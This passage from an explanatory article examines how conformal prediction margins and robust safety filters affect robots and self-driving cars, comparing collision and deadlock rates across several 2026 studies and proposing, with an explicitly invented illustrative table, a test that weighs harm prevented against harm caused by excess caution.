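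The guarantee is an average over all cases. If nine in ten pedestrians are adults who always stay within the margin and the tenth is a child who never does, the margin still meets its 90% target. The guarantee also assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, so that their order would not matter (exchangeability). In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), the share of errors inside the margin could temporarily fall below the 90% target in unfamiliar scenes. The designers also trimmed the margins so that the robot could get through, which removes the guarantee.

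### When the margin changes people's behaviour

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that people's reactions stay the same, but a robot can break this assumption by using its new margin. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a slow car may wait for a faster one, so errors recorded with one style of driving may not apply to another. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem because the margin changes how the car drives, which changes how people move, which changes the margin the car needs. Trautman's cooperative planner predicted such reactions.

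Binny and Dixit measured the effect in 200 simulated encounters between two vehicles, allowing 30 seconds for each run. One vehicle used a conformal margin, and the other avoided collisions without one.

| Margin | Collided | Ran out of time | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 0% | 57.0% |
| Calculated once | 0% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Recalculated after each change in driving | 0.5% | 3.0% | 96.5% |
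| Recalculated, with the predictor retrained | 1.5% | 1.5% | 97.0% |

The middle column shows the runs that neither ended in a collision nor finished, which is the nearest measure of freezing. Binny and Dixit report that the margin that was calculated only once caused deadlocks. It was much too wide, because the other vehicle left the predicted region only 0.3% of the time and the limit was 15%.

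Retraining, in the last row, had the highest completion rate but may not have been the safest option overall. Compared with the wide margin calculated once, it prevented eight stuck runs per hundred but added 1.5 collisions. If a collision does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as a stuck run, the wide margin was the better choice. The difference in collisions could also be due to chance, since it was only three against none in 200 runs.

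Reactions can make a margin too narrow as well as too wide. When three vehicles all used margins, the margin calculated once missed 40.4% of the time, against a limit of 10%. The retrained version missed 7.1% of the time and had no collisions.

A recalculated margin settles only if each change to it leads to a smaller change the next time. Without retraining, the three-vehicle margins started to shift again after seeming to settle. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead start with a margin wide enough to be safe. Each time the driving changes, they add an allowance for how far people's behaviour could shift in response. This keeps the guarantee in every round, but it requires a known limit on how strongly people react, and a designer would have to guess that limit for a street.

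### Filters that reject everything

A safety filter, like the one that overrode the planner near the crest of the hill, is called robust if it accepts only actions that would keep the vehicle safe under every disturbance up to an assumed size.

Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s², but its filter assumes that a slippery road may take away up to *w* of that. Ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance from speed *v* is

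*v*² / (2 × (6 − *w*)).

At 50 km/h, the stopping distance is 16 m if *w* is 0, 32 m if it is 3 and 96 m if it is 5. If *w* is 6, no distance is long enough, so every action fails the check while the car is moving, including full braking. The filter must still output an action, and if it brakes, there is no assurance that braking is safe. If the assumed disturbances also include what other drivers might do, even standing still can fail the check.

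Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, record these moments instead of assuming that the fallback is safe. Their planner treats the conformal margin as a preference when it proposes a path, then checks the path against the full margin. If the path fails, the filter tries a set of slower or turning manoeuvres, and finally braking. Leaving out pedestrians the robot failed to track and a term that shrinks over time, their guarantee is

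share of time too close to someone ≤ target + share of time when no action passed.

If the target is 10% and the robot has no passing action 30% of the time, it can be too close up to 40% of the time without breaking the guarantee. Widening the margin to reach a 5% target could therefore weaken the guarantee if the robot then has no passing action much more often.

Guo and colleagues compared this design with an older planner that treats the margin as a strict limit. In simulations with eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, the older planner took 102 s on average and never finished in time, while theirs took 39 s. The older planner's margin sometimes became infinite when its predictions went wrong.

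In a crowd moving in all directions, the robot finished every run with the new kind of margin, compared with 20% of runs with the older one, but it collided in 20% of runs instead of 10%. If each setting had ten runs, as in the main comparison, that is two collisions against one. Even a planner with no collisions in ten runs could have a true collision rate of about 26%, so these results are good evidence about delay but poor evidence about safety.

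### A safer system that got stuck more often

Qu, Huang and colleagues (November 2026), in *SAFER*, report on both collisions and blocked traffic over much longer drives. Their simulated car compares 270 possible manoeuvres ten times a second. It predicts the next 1.6 s of each manoeuvre and penalises it for the estimated chance of a collision, so it weighs risk but sets no limit on it. The researchers tested each version on 228 drives and counted a drive as blocked if the car was stuck for 90 s.

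| Version | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Drives blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision penalty | 20.6 | 31.7 | 7.0% |
| With penalty | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.8% |
| After 500,000 steps of practice | 10.8 | 20.7 | 11.0% |
| After 1,000,000 steps of practice | 8.8 | 20.6 | 6.6% |
| Retrained on extra data | 5.5 | 16.0 | 11.0% |

The extra data included 2.5 million steps in which pedestrians stepped into the car's path on purpose. After retraining, collisions fell, and blocked drives rose from about 15 to 25. The staged pedestrians may have made the car too cautious, because a model that sees people step out so often may come to expect it. The comparison cannot confirm this, because Qu and colleagues also added four million steps from less competent drivers and trained the model again from the start. The car had also been blocked just as often halfway through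 its earlier practice, before it had any of the extra data.

The collision penalty also doesn't explain the blocking. After it was added, pedestrian collisions fell by more than a third and blocked drives became slightly rarer. The retrained car's estimated collision risk stayed below 4% in all 300 stretches of driving without a collision. This is evidence against a general exaggeration of risk, though the test was designed for moving cars and may not cover the moments when the car was stuck.

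Getting stuck did not make every system safer either. TD-MPC2, another planning method trained on the same data, was blocked in 53% of drives. It hit pedestrians 5.6 times per 100 km, about as often as the retrained car, and collided with vehicles more often than that car, at 27.2 times per 100 km.

The benchmark's overall score rose by 0.03 after retraining, which could be chance. Each pedestrian collision halves the score, whether the impact was slight or fatal. A blocked drive lowers the score only according to the distance the car failed to cover, so the score doesn't include the effect on people waiting behind the car.

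### A test that could find net harm

Existing tests can measure excess caution without counting it as a failure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, graded the open-source driving software Autoware on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Autoware over-reacted to vehicles cutting in ahead in 81% of cases but passed that test, because only collisions counted as failures. It also hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases, so a single setting for caution would not have fixed both problems.

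A test of added uncertainty should change only the amount added. Designers would run the same software through the same simulated scenes, first with its uncertainty set to the best estimate, then with that estimate doubled, quadrupled and so on. They could then count the crashes that each increase prevents and causes, as aviation analysts did for TCAS.

Liu and colleagues use a simulator that makes dangerous events more common, because waiting for hidden pedestrians to step out at a realistic rate would take too long. The simulator then corrects for this in the results. If pedestrians step out 1,000 times as often as in reality, each collision with one counts as a thousandth of a collision. Before adding the test car, the researchers checked that their simulated human drivers crashed at a realistic rate, and found 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

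In a simulation, the vehicles behind the car must react when it slows down. In another benchmark that Qu and colleagues used, the other vehicles replay recorded journeys and may drive into a car that slows down, which exaggerates the danger of braking. The occlusion tests understated that danger because they included no vehicles behind the car. A fair mix of following vehicles would include attentive drivers, distracted drivers and motorcyclists, and the simulation would continue after the car had left, to catch crashes between other road users.

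For each crash, the designers would estimate everyone's injuries from the impact speed and the kind of road user, and report the injuries for each kind separately. They would also record how long the car held up other traffic, giving extra weight to delays to ambulances and fire engines. Some runs should put hundreds of the cars in one district, because the San Francisco power cut exposed a problem that a test of one car would have missed.

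These invented results, in units of harm per million kilometres, show what such a test could reveal.

| Inflation | Harm to people ahead or hidden | Harm to people behind | Harm from blocked traffic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 1 | 51 |
| × 2 | 20 | 14 | 2 | 36 |
| × 4 | 12 | 24 | 6 | 42 |
| × 8 | 10 | 45 | 20 | 75 |

Designers who counted only harm to people ahead of the car would choose the highest setting, which does more total harm than no inflation. Total harm is lowest when uncertainty is set to twice the best estimate, although people behind the car are worse off at that setting than with no inflation.

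The designers should then repeat the calculation with different values for the numbers they are least sure of. If hidden people step out twice as often as assumed, the first column doubles and × 4 becomes the best setting, with a total of 54 compared with 56 for × 2. If they step out half as often, × 2 is still the best. Better data on how often people step out would help the designers choose between × 2 and × 4, but they can already rule out × 8.
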